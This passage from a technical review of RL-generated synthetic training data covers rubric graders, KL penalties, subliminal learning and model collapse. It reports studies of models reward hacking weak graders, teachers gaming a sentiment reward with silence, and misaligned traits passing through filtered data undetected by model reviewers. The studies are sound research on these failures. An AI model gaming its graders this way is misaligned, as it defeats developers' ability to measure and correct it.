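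In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers medical and science questions. They trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, checked the results. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the stronger grader agreed on 92% in each subject.

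Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and counted how often all three panel members rejected that credit:

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the whole panel thought were missing. The weak grader's scores kept rising, but the score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with the stronger grader raised the HealthBench score to 0.319. Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrongly earned credit to the smaller model. All the main runs used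 a KL penalty of 0.01, which was evidently not enough to prevent this.

The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal proportions. Suppose a criterion requires a text to state that the Delphi method began in the United States in the 1950s. A grader might accept a text that gives only the country. It might count a passing reference to the Cold War as stating the decade. Or it might accept any paragraph about the method's history. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions.

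A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse text if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

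This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false statement it might add. The trained model wrote answers almost three times as long, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so the 78.4% partly reflects that instruction. The fall in factual correctness is the more worrying result for anyone who generates training documents this way.

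A stronger grader is the best-supported remedy for the grader's own mistakes, and stopping training early limits the damage from those that remain. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak grader's scores gave no reason to stop.

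Early stopping can preserve a real improvement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model, and the main runs had no KL penalty. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They also limited plans to 750 words, because longer plans met more criteria. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. However, the experts found the new plans less feasible, and on feasibility the frozen copy's scores had risen while Claude's had fallen.

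Comparing two graders throughout training makes this kind of divergence easier to detect. In the protocol of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training grader and a stronger model from another family score the same answers every 20 steps. A constant bias in either grader would leave the gap in scores unchanged, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training grader's errors. Testing graders before training is less informative because RL will later produce answers that the test does not cover. For example, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes choosing a grader by its agreement with three frontier models on 40 answers from the untrained model.

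A panel can work reasonably well as a filter but fail as a reward. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference. The answer format left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training on those judgements, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When a panel of three model families supplied the reward instead, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

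The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, so that it answered 76% to 88% of problems correctly, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. Generators that are often wrong therefore have the most room for this kind of hacking. One example is SynPro's untrained question writer, which was faithful only about a third of the time.

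Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before grading the one it is given. When told to recompute the answer while checking, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though the answer being graded was already in the prompt. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, but it had been following the answer it was given. In a separate run, rewarding only answers that matched the judge's independent solution kept wrong acceptances at zero.

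Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if it usually knows the answer, which agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. On programming problems, committing first improved an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. The method also needs answers that a program can match, and a synthetic document has no single final answer. A developer could turn a document's claims into short questions, such as when the Delphi method began, and have the grader answer them before reading it. Zhou leaves extensions to open-ended text for future work.

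### Errors no single document contains

A grader that reads one document at a time can't detect that the collection is repetitive. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in documents it had generated to teach models particular beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written most of the documents, and Apollo's researchers considered them high quality. Sarah Chen is a believable name for a scientist or an official, so using it isn't a flaw in any single document.

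Repetition across documents comes from asking a model to make the same choice many times. Suppose a generator gives 5% of its invented experts the same name, when only one real expert in 10,000 has it. In 10,000 documents with one expert each, the name will appear about 500 times instead of once. Scoring each document more carefully won't correct this, and neither will a KL penalty if the reference model overuses the same name.

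Apollo changed the generation prompt to list names, phrases and other patterns to avoid, and inserted randomly chosen names for the generator to use. The list covers only repetitions that someone has noticed, and a generator that can't use Sarah Chen may overuse another name. Random names are a more dependable fix because they don't come from the model. NVIDIA also drew names and states at random for its legal exercises. However, Apollo did not report how far the count fell, and possible arguments or narrative structures are much harder to list than names.

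One researcher suggested Base-Refine as a more reliable alternative to the list. A base model writes the first draft, and an instruction-tuned model then corrects and improves it. Because a base model imitates its whole training corpus, the drafts should vary more in names, openings and style. The main risk is that the second model will remove this variety, so a developer would need to measure it after the final edit.

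There is better evidence for starting each document from a different real page. Yu and Xiong found in a cluster test that trained rewrites can keep nearly the same broad mix of topics as their sources. But names and phrases can still repeat within a topic. A program that counts them across the whole corpus can find these repeats with little compute, and the developer can then rewrite or remove some of the documents.

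### Traits that survive filtering

Even a corpus with no suspicious words or repetitions can pass on an unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They used a program to discard any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

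Harmful traits passed through as well. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it write lists of numbers, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models. Similar effects appeared when the training data was code or written-out solutions to mathematics problems. Language models that examined the data could not reliably detect the trait.

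The effect depends on the student starting from the same or very similar parameters as the teacher, the model that wrote the data. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pick up the teacher's trait. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same parameters, could pass traits to each other. Putting the same numbers in the student's prompt, instead of training it on them, did not have this effect.

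Cloud and colleagues prove a simplified version of the result. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters have changed by a small amount *d*, and that this change produced the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *Jd*. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

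*d*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the training inputs are about, imitating the teacher cannot move the student in the opposite direction from *d*, and it usually moves the student some way along it. A student with unrelated parameters has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply. The proof covers one small step with the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps and filtered samples, so it helps to explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

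The best-supported remedy is to use different base models for the generator and the student. RePro's students started from random parameters, unrelated to those of either generator, so this kind of transfer is unlikely there. It is more of a concern when a model trains on its own filtered output, or when a developer fine-tunes a student from the generator's base model. In these cases, if RL has given the generator a bias that its grader rewards, the student may still acquire that bias after the developer deletes every document that shows it.

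## Why does staying close to the reference model not make the data true?

A KL penalty is calculated only from the probabilities that two models assign to a text, without using any outside facts. It can still make text more accurate, because a capable reference model usually gives true statements about well-known subjects a higher probability than false ones. How much it helps depends on how often the reference model is right and whether the errors that RL introduces add many nats to the KL divergence.

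### The reference model makes mistakes too

Suppose the reference model wrongly dates the Delphi method to the 1930s in 30% of its texts on the subject. A generator with zero KL divergence from the reference makes the same mistake equally often. Removing the wrong texts while keeping the others in proportion raises the divergence to −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If the reference is wrong 90% of the time, the same correction raises it to 2.3 nats. The penalty for correcting a mistake is therefore largest on the subjects where the reference is wrong most often. In the Bayesian terms of Korbak and colleagues, overturning a strong prior takes strong evidence, which a grader can't supply if it can't identify the right date.

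A generator can stay close to a reference model trained on reliable writers and still be far from those writers, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the writers never make a certain error, but the reference model, which has learned from a limited sample of their work, makes it 1% of the time. By the usual standard the reference has learned well, since the divergence of the writers from the reference is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A generator identical to the reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the writers, because it sometimes makes an error they never make.

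A good model can give some probability to things its sources never do. Cohen and colleagues show why for an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation of its training text and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of situation arises, then switches to maximising the reward. Both fit the past text equally well, so the learner has to give the switching version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch. A generator can therefore adopt the switch with at most Δ bits of KL divergence, however careful the original writers were. More training text makes simple new situations scarcer, but extremely slowly.

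No real language model learns this way, so the theorem doesn't predict how often one will err. But the mechanism is still relevant to obscure facts. When the training text contains little about a fact, a good model spreads its probability over several answers. If the reference model gives ten possible dates 10% each, a generator that always picks the same date has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from it, whether that date is right or wrong.

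Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would assign each continuation the lowest probability it has under any explanation that remains plausible, and request a person's help when those probabilities add up to too little. With high probability, a generator close to that reference would be at least as close to the trusted writers as it is to the reference. The researchers don't know of a practical way to build such a model.

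### A small average can hide a common fault

KL divergence is an average over everything the generator writes, so a large change in a small share of documents can barely move it. Suppose one in a million of the reference's documents contains an invented quotation from a certain official, and after RL 1% of the generator's documents do. If all other documents keep their relative proportions, the divergence is

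0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999)

= 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.082 nats per document.

In a corpus of ten million documents, the quotation now appears about 100,000 times instead of ten. Removing a tenth of the reference's documents for bad grammar would produce a larger divergence than this change does, 0.105 nats.

The penalty does fall on the documents that contain the quotation. Each is 10,000 times as common as under the reference model, a log ratio of 9.2 nats, so at *β* = 0.04 it loses about 0.37 points. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty gives the quotation a 1% share if the grader overrates it by about that much. At RePro's weight of 0.005, an advantage of 0.046 points is enough. With an advantage of 0.1 at the same weight, more than 99% of the best generator's documents would contain the quotation, though a short training run might never reach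 that share.

A fault that affects every document can also add little to the KL divergence if it is already common in the reference model's output. Suppose half of the reference's articles open with a definition and all of the generator's do. This difference adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, per article, which is just over 0.001 nats per token in a 500-token article.

### When the reward has no upper limit

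In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version of the rare-pattern argument. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and assume the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Under that assumption, some generators have both an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

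Their construction picks a very high reward *t* and raises the share of texts that score above it to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. Those texts score at least *t* each, so they add at least *c* to the average, whatever *t* is. Suppose that the share of the reference's texts scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³, and let *c* be 10:

| *t* | Reference's share above *t* | Generator's share above *t* | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
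|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If true quality is light-tailed, it can't rise much at such a small divergence, so nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that such generators exist. RL may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

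The same paper also contains the best counterargument. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the best generator's true quality without limit. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous.

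They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score highly. A generator that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its outputs would gain only about 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from the reference would be 13.35 nats. The divergence is this large because the reference, Llama 2's chat model, gave the sequence a log probability of about −1,340. In the example above, using an invented quotation in fluent English at the same 1% rate gave a divergence of 0.082 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish but much less well against errors that read like ordinary text.

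Rubric scores are usually bounded. The weighted average used by Gunjal and colleagues, for example, runs from 0 to 1, so a pattern in 1% of documents can raise the average score by at most 0.01. GRPO adds another limit when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight drafts, none can be more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above the average, however high its reward. But the same division magnifies small errors. If seven drafts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last is also 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so a slight bias in the grader can determine the update.

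A bounded score can still mislead, because a grader's error is rarely independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad texts, and noisy but right on average for middling ones. As selection becomes stricter, nearly all the highest scores go to middling texts that were overrated by chance, so quality stops improving. A grader that is accurate on famous facts but unreliable on obscure ones could behave similarly. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why reward models with light tails still fail under heavy optimization.

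### Similar wording, different meaning

Suppose the reference model continues "American military research in the" with "1930s" 10% of the time. A generator that always writes "1930s" adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence and makes the document false. A second generator leaves the date alone but changes the wording in fifty other places, always using a phrase that the reference model would use half the time. This adds about 35 nats and changes no facts. A developer who watched only the KL would therefore worry more about the second generator.

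Even with a KL penalty strong enough to guarantee natural English, a generator can write well-made paragraphs that lead to a false conclusion. The penalty mostly affects the choice of the next few words, so a plan or an argument can go wrong while each sentence remains likely under the reference model.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a related gap between actions and their results. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal in the situations a starting policy usually meets. For example, a designer who wants shorter commutes might reward average traffic speed, because the two go together in ordinary driving. The paper calls it reward hacking when optimising the proxy produces a worse result on the true goal than the starting policy did. RePro's fastText grader fits this description, since RL satisfied it with academic phrasing alone.

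The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing how often the policies reach each situation, since a small change in steering can take a car somewhere else entirely. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which for two distributions *q* and *p* is

Σ *q*(*y*)² / *p*(*y*) − 1.

A suitable penalty of this kind provably guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and a weaker penalty is enough when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language-model training, this penalty limited reward hacking better than the standard one.

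For a single document, the "situation" is just the text so far, and the KL divergences of the tokens already add up to that of the whole document. The change to chi-squared would matter more. When the probability of the invented quotation rises from one in a million to 1%, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, compared with a KL of 0.082. Chi-squared would therefore discourage rare patterns far more strongly, but it would discourage rare truths as much as rare errors. Always writing a decade that the reference gives 10% of the time, such as "1930s", produces a chi-squared divergence of 9 whether the decade is right or wrong.

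In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a small divergence led to very different behaviour. They had Mixtral, an open base model, play a student in a written conversation, and trained a second policy to play the teacher. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the teacher's design capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

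The trained teachers often said nothing. An empty message tended to bring an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, a safe 0.5 out of 1. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a teacher always do something that the reference model does in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. A silent teacher is easy to judge, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a weak judge by current standards. It preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers and 89% with the 20-nat ones.

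Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation had fallen silent, the reference model also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing it added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Synthetic documents could go wrong in the same way. If the first paragraph of a history invents a treaty, the reference model will give a fairly high probability to later paragraphs about the treaty's signatories and collapse, so the generator can elaborate on the invention with almost no further divergence.

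### The penalty also blocks improvement

A KL penalty resists correct changes as well as false ones, so it can also limit how much a model improves. Goel and colleagues measured this effect while developing a model that writes research plans. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 30-billion-parameter grader, once with a small KL penalty and once without, and had Claude 4 Sonnet score the plans on validation problems. The model met 12.0% of the rubric items before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty, and 29.7% after training without it.

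The advantage of training without the penalty appeared only after some training. On some guidelines, such as whether a plan gave a detailed and specific solution, only the model trained with the penalty got worse late in the run. Goel and colleagues also read the plans and found no obvious signs of reward hacking. They thought removing the penalty had led to more specific details and fewer unsupported claims.

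This is good evidence that even a small penalty can hold back real improvement, but it doesn't show that training without one is safe. The project's larger model also trained without a penalty, and Claude's scores for it eventually stopped keeping pace with those from its own grader. Research plans are also an easy test, because they describe work not yet done and specific detail usually makes them more useful. In a document about Gallipoli, rewarding specific detail can produce a precise but false date.

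### Does the penalty limit overoptimization?

The classic evidence that staying close might make the data true is a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, Gao's team built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely on a base model's own text. They then optimised the proxy and measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence from the base model. As the divergence grew, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola, so a developer who stopped near the top would keep most of the gain.

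The top is hard to locate because it depends on the grader's errors and can't be read from the KL value. A rising KL also isn't necessarily a bad sign. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty in which the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates, and he describes its shape as healthy.

*Rubric Dropout* found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. In medical training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Randomly omitting about half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall from 21.5 points to 16.4, without changing how far the model was allowed to move from the reference model. Omitting criteria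 at random makes it harder for the model to rely on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the penalty itself at several strengths. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. Coverage uses detailed HealthBench criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria on which physicians had agreed, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Each trained row is an average of three runs:

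| Model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| *β* = 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| *β* = 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| *β* = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| *β* = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

A model trained without the penalty wrote 10,890 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever", and it failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion is that the response should not bury the referral in a long answer.

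The two smaller KL penalties removed most of the gain in coverage but almost none of the damage to appropriateness. The largest prevented most of the damage, so the penalty can limit overoptimization. But it did this by keeping the model close to where it started, and less than two points of the original 5.5-point gain in coverage remained. These runs added Schulman's estimate of the KL to the loss. Shah and colleagues found that this combination gives an incorrect update, so a penalty applied another way might have done better.

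The penalty worked much better with a stricter reward. The same paper sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, which is close to a hard gate. With no penalty, this reward produced scores of 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. At *β* = 0.01, the scores were 48.0 and 30.5, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the ordinary weighted sum at the same *β*. The protection a given *β* provides therefore depends heavily on what the reward encourages the generator to do.

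Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, though it also lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. The best answers available were better than the reference model's, and a penalty that only pulls a generator back towards the reference doesn't help it find them.

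## What happens when generating, grading and retraining are repeated?

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model once on the best of several written answers improved it. A developer could repeat this for many rounds, using the improved model to write the new answers each time. Repeatedly retraining a model on generated text can end in model collapse if nothing filters the text. If a verifier accepts or rejects each example, the outcome depends on what the verifier treats as correct. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple statistical model and tests it on images and news summaries.

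### A simple model of the loop

The statistical model is linear regression. A student has to learn how a quantity *y* depends on a list of measurements *x*, where

*y* = *x*·*θ*\* + noise.

Here *θ*\* is the list of true coefficients, and *x*·*θ*\* is the sum of the measurements, each multiplied by its coefficient. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. The student first estimates *θ*\* from real examples.

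The verifier has its own list of coefficients, *θ*_c, which may be wrong. It accepts an example if

|*y* − *x*·*θ*_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*_c,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* as a vector, *σ*_c allows for noise, and *r* controls strictness, with a smaller *r* being stricter. The verifier's bias is the distance between *θ*_c and *θ*\*. The developer gets only a yes or no for each example and never learns *θ*_c.

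In each round, the student generates values of *y* from its current estimate plus fresh noise. The verifier filters them, and the developer fits a new estimate to the accepted examples alone. The developer therefore uses the real examples only for the first estimate.

### Why one round can help

The first estimate is partly wrong by chance, because the real sample is small. If the estimate is too high, more of the student's high values fall outside the accepted range, so the average of the accepted values moves back down. Filtering can therefore remove chance error, but it adds a systematic error if the accepted range is in the wrong place. Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

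error = synthetic variance + verification variance + squared verification bias.

Synthetic variance comes from the limited number of accepted examples and shrinks as that number grows. Verification variance is the random error from the first estimate that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the systematic error that the verifier adds.

Suppose the student has to estimate a single number from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error of their average is 1/100, or 0.01. The verifier has no bias and accepts values within 1 of the true number, which leaves the accepted values with about 0.29 of the original variance. After one round with 1,000 accepted values, the expected squared error is approximately

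0.29/1,000 + 0.29²/100 = 0.0011,

about a ninth of what it was. The improvement comes from the verifier, which supplied information about where the true number lies.

If the centre of the accepted range is off by more than about 0.13, the added bias outweighs this gain. With 100 times as much real and synthetic data, the limit falls to about 0.013, so a verifier that helps a weak student can make a good one worse.

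### Where many rounds lead

The main theorem concerns the student's distance from *θ*_c, the verifier's belief. After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance is at most

*ρ*^(2*k*) × (starting squared distance) + a noise term,

where *ρ* is a constant between 0 and 1. The first part shrinks towards zero with every round. The noise term also goes to zero if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. The student then converges to the verifier's belief, and reaches the truth only if that belief is true. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction. Larger samples can then stop chance errors from building up, but they can't correct errors already there.

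A noise-free example shows the consequences. The truth is 1.0, the verifier's belief is 1.2, and each round removes 30% of the distance between the student's estimate and 1.2. The table gives the error of three students, measured from the truth:

| Starting estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
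| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In every round, the student that starts at 2.0 improves and the one that starts at 1.1 gets worse. The student that starts at 0.5 passes close to the truth on its way to 1.2, so stopping after four rounds would produce a much better student than continuing. A developer couldn't use scores from the same verifier to decide when to stop, because they would keep improving as the student approached 1.2.

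A stricter verifier makes the student converge faster, but to the same point, the centre of the accepted range. In the version with a single unknown number, when the verifier accepts values within 1.8 standard deviations of its estimate, each round removes about 30% of the remaining distance to that point once the student is close. Narrowing the range to 1 standard deviation raises this to about 71%.

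The accepted range needs both an upper and a lower limit. Yi and colleagues prove that if a verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. RePro's length reward similarly sets a maximum length but no minimum. Used alone for many rounds, such a rule could make texts shorter and shorter.

Strictness also has drawbacks that the theorem leaves out because it assumes enough examples pass. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier with no bias and let the questions vary at random. They show that a stricter verifier doesn't always produce a better student, because fewer examples pass and those that do may be skewed towards questions the student already answers well. When they retrained only some of the student's parameters, the error fell and then rose as the verifier became stricter. They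 also found that a moderate amount of randomness in the student's answers can work better than very little, since a verifier can only select from the answers it receives.

### Tests on images and summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 of them. The verifier was a second network that had learned to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, it kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that looked most real, and the researchers retrained the generator on those.

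They measured quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The best generator reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images became much worse. The best verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator benefited indirectly from data it had never received. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued earlier or declined. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID, as the one-round calculation would suggest.

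As predicted, a second measure improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. This was the negative evidence lower bound, which reflects how well the generator accounts for unseen real images; lower is better. It ended near 111, against 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images per round changed how quickly it improved but had little effect on its final value. FID kept improving during the later rounds, so a developer who tracked only the sharpness of the digits would have missed the decline.

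The language test started with SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, fine-tuned on an eighth of the XSUM news-summary training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles and was then retrained on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while the score of a version retrained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around its starting value.

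The verifier in this test used the real reference summary for every article, so it was more like an answer key than an ordinary grader. The result supports the claim that good outside information can sustain a loop, but it doesn't show that a language model grading from its own knowledge would do the same. The test also didn't examine what happens when the verifier's information is wrong.

### How good the verifier has to be

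Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for verifier quality in a single round of training. Their student learns to put items into one of two classes, using labels from a generator that is wrong with probability *p*. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which is the same as

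*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*).

With unlimited data, the student is always right if the share of wrong outputs before filtering is below a threshold, and always wrong if it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. The lenient judges in AICET's report accepted about 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones, which would raise the threshold only to 56%.

The sharp threshold depends on the student learning the majority label. A language model trained to write documents tends instead to reproduce the proportions in its training data. If 8% of the documents about the Delphi method give the wrong decade, the model may keep making that mistake about 8% of the time.

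For such a model, repetition can help or harm, depending on which errors the verifier accepts. If 10% of documents are wrong at first, and a verifier as lenient as AICET's judges accepts or rejects each wrong document at random, ten rounds of filtering and retraining reduce the wrong share to under 1%. If the verifier instead always accepts the same three quarters of the errors, because it shares the generator's errors, and always rejects the rest, the wrong share falls to 8% after one round. It then climbs to 11% after ten, because the verifier keeps rejecting a few correct documents and none of the remaining wrong ones. Testing the verifier's overall accuracy before training would give the same result in both cases.

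Feng and colleagues also tested real generators. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers was less accurate than the original. Filtering with the true answers nearly doubled accuracy.

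In the news-summary test, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the Llama-2 generator but was worse at selecting among the generator's summaries. A student trained on Llama-3's selections did about as well as one trained on random selections, and training on the generator's own selections worked better. Both models selected by perplexity, favoring summaries to which they assigned high probability, so the result may not apply to a grader with a rubric. It does suggest testing a verifier on the generator's output before training on the verifier's selections.

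A filter can't keep a correct answer that the generator never writes. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) add outside answers for the questions the model still gets wrong. They prove that the model eventually answers almost every question correctly if a nonzero share *β* of the outside answers, however small, is correct in each round. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/*β*. However, the proof assumes a verifier that judges the model's own answers perfectly.

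They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
| Five rounds, unfiltered | 15.3% |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Five rounds, correct answers plus weak outside answers | 44.6% |
| One round on solutions written by people | 36.9% |

The outside answers were simulated with further attempts by the original Gemma model. On a smaller set of programming problems, these answers raised accuracy on the training problems but made little difference to test accuracy. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. For a history article, the developer would have the outside answers but no perfect verifier.

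Even correct labels from an outside source may not cover the mistakes that a verifier misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates a simple classifier whose teacher supplies the correct label for every item the verifier rejects. Mistakes that a flawed verifier accepted never reached the teacher. With that verifier, the error rate of the output that users received fell from 33% to 25% over eight rounds and levelled off, while a perfect verifier brought it to zero. The classifier's own error rate, however, was only about two percentage points higher than in a matched run with a perfect verifier.

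### How far a linear model applies to text

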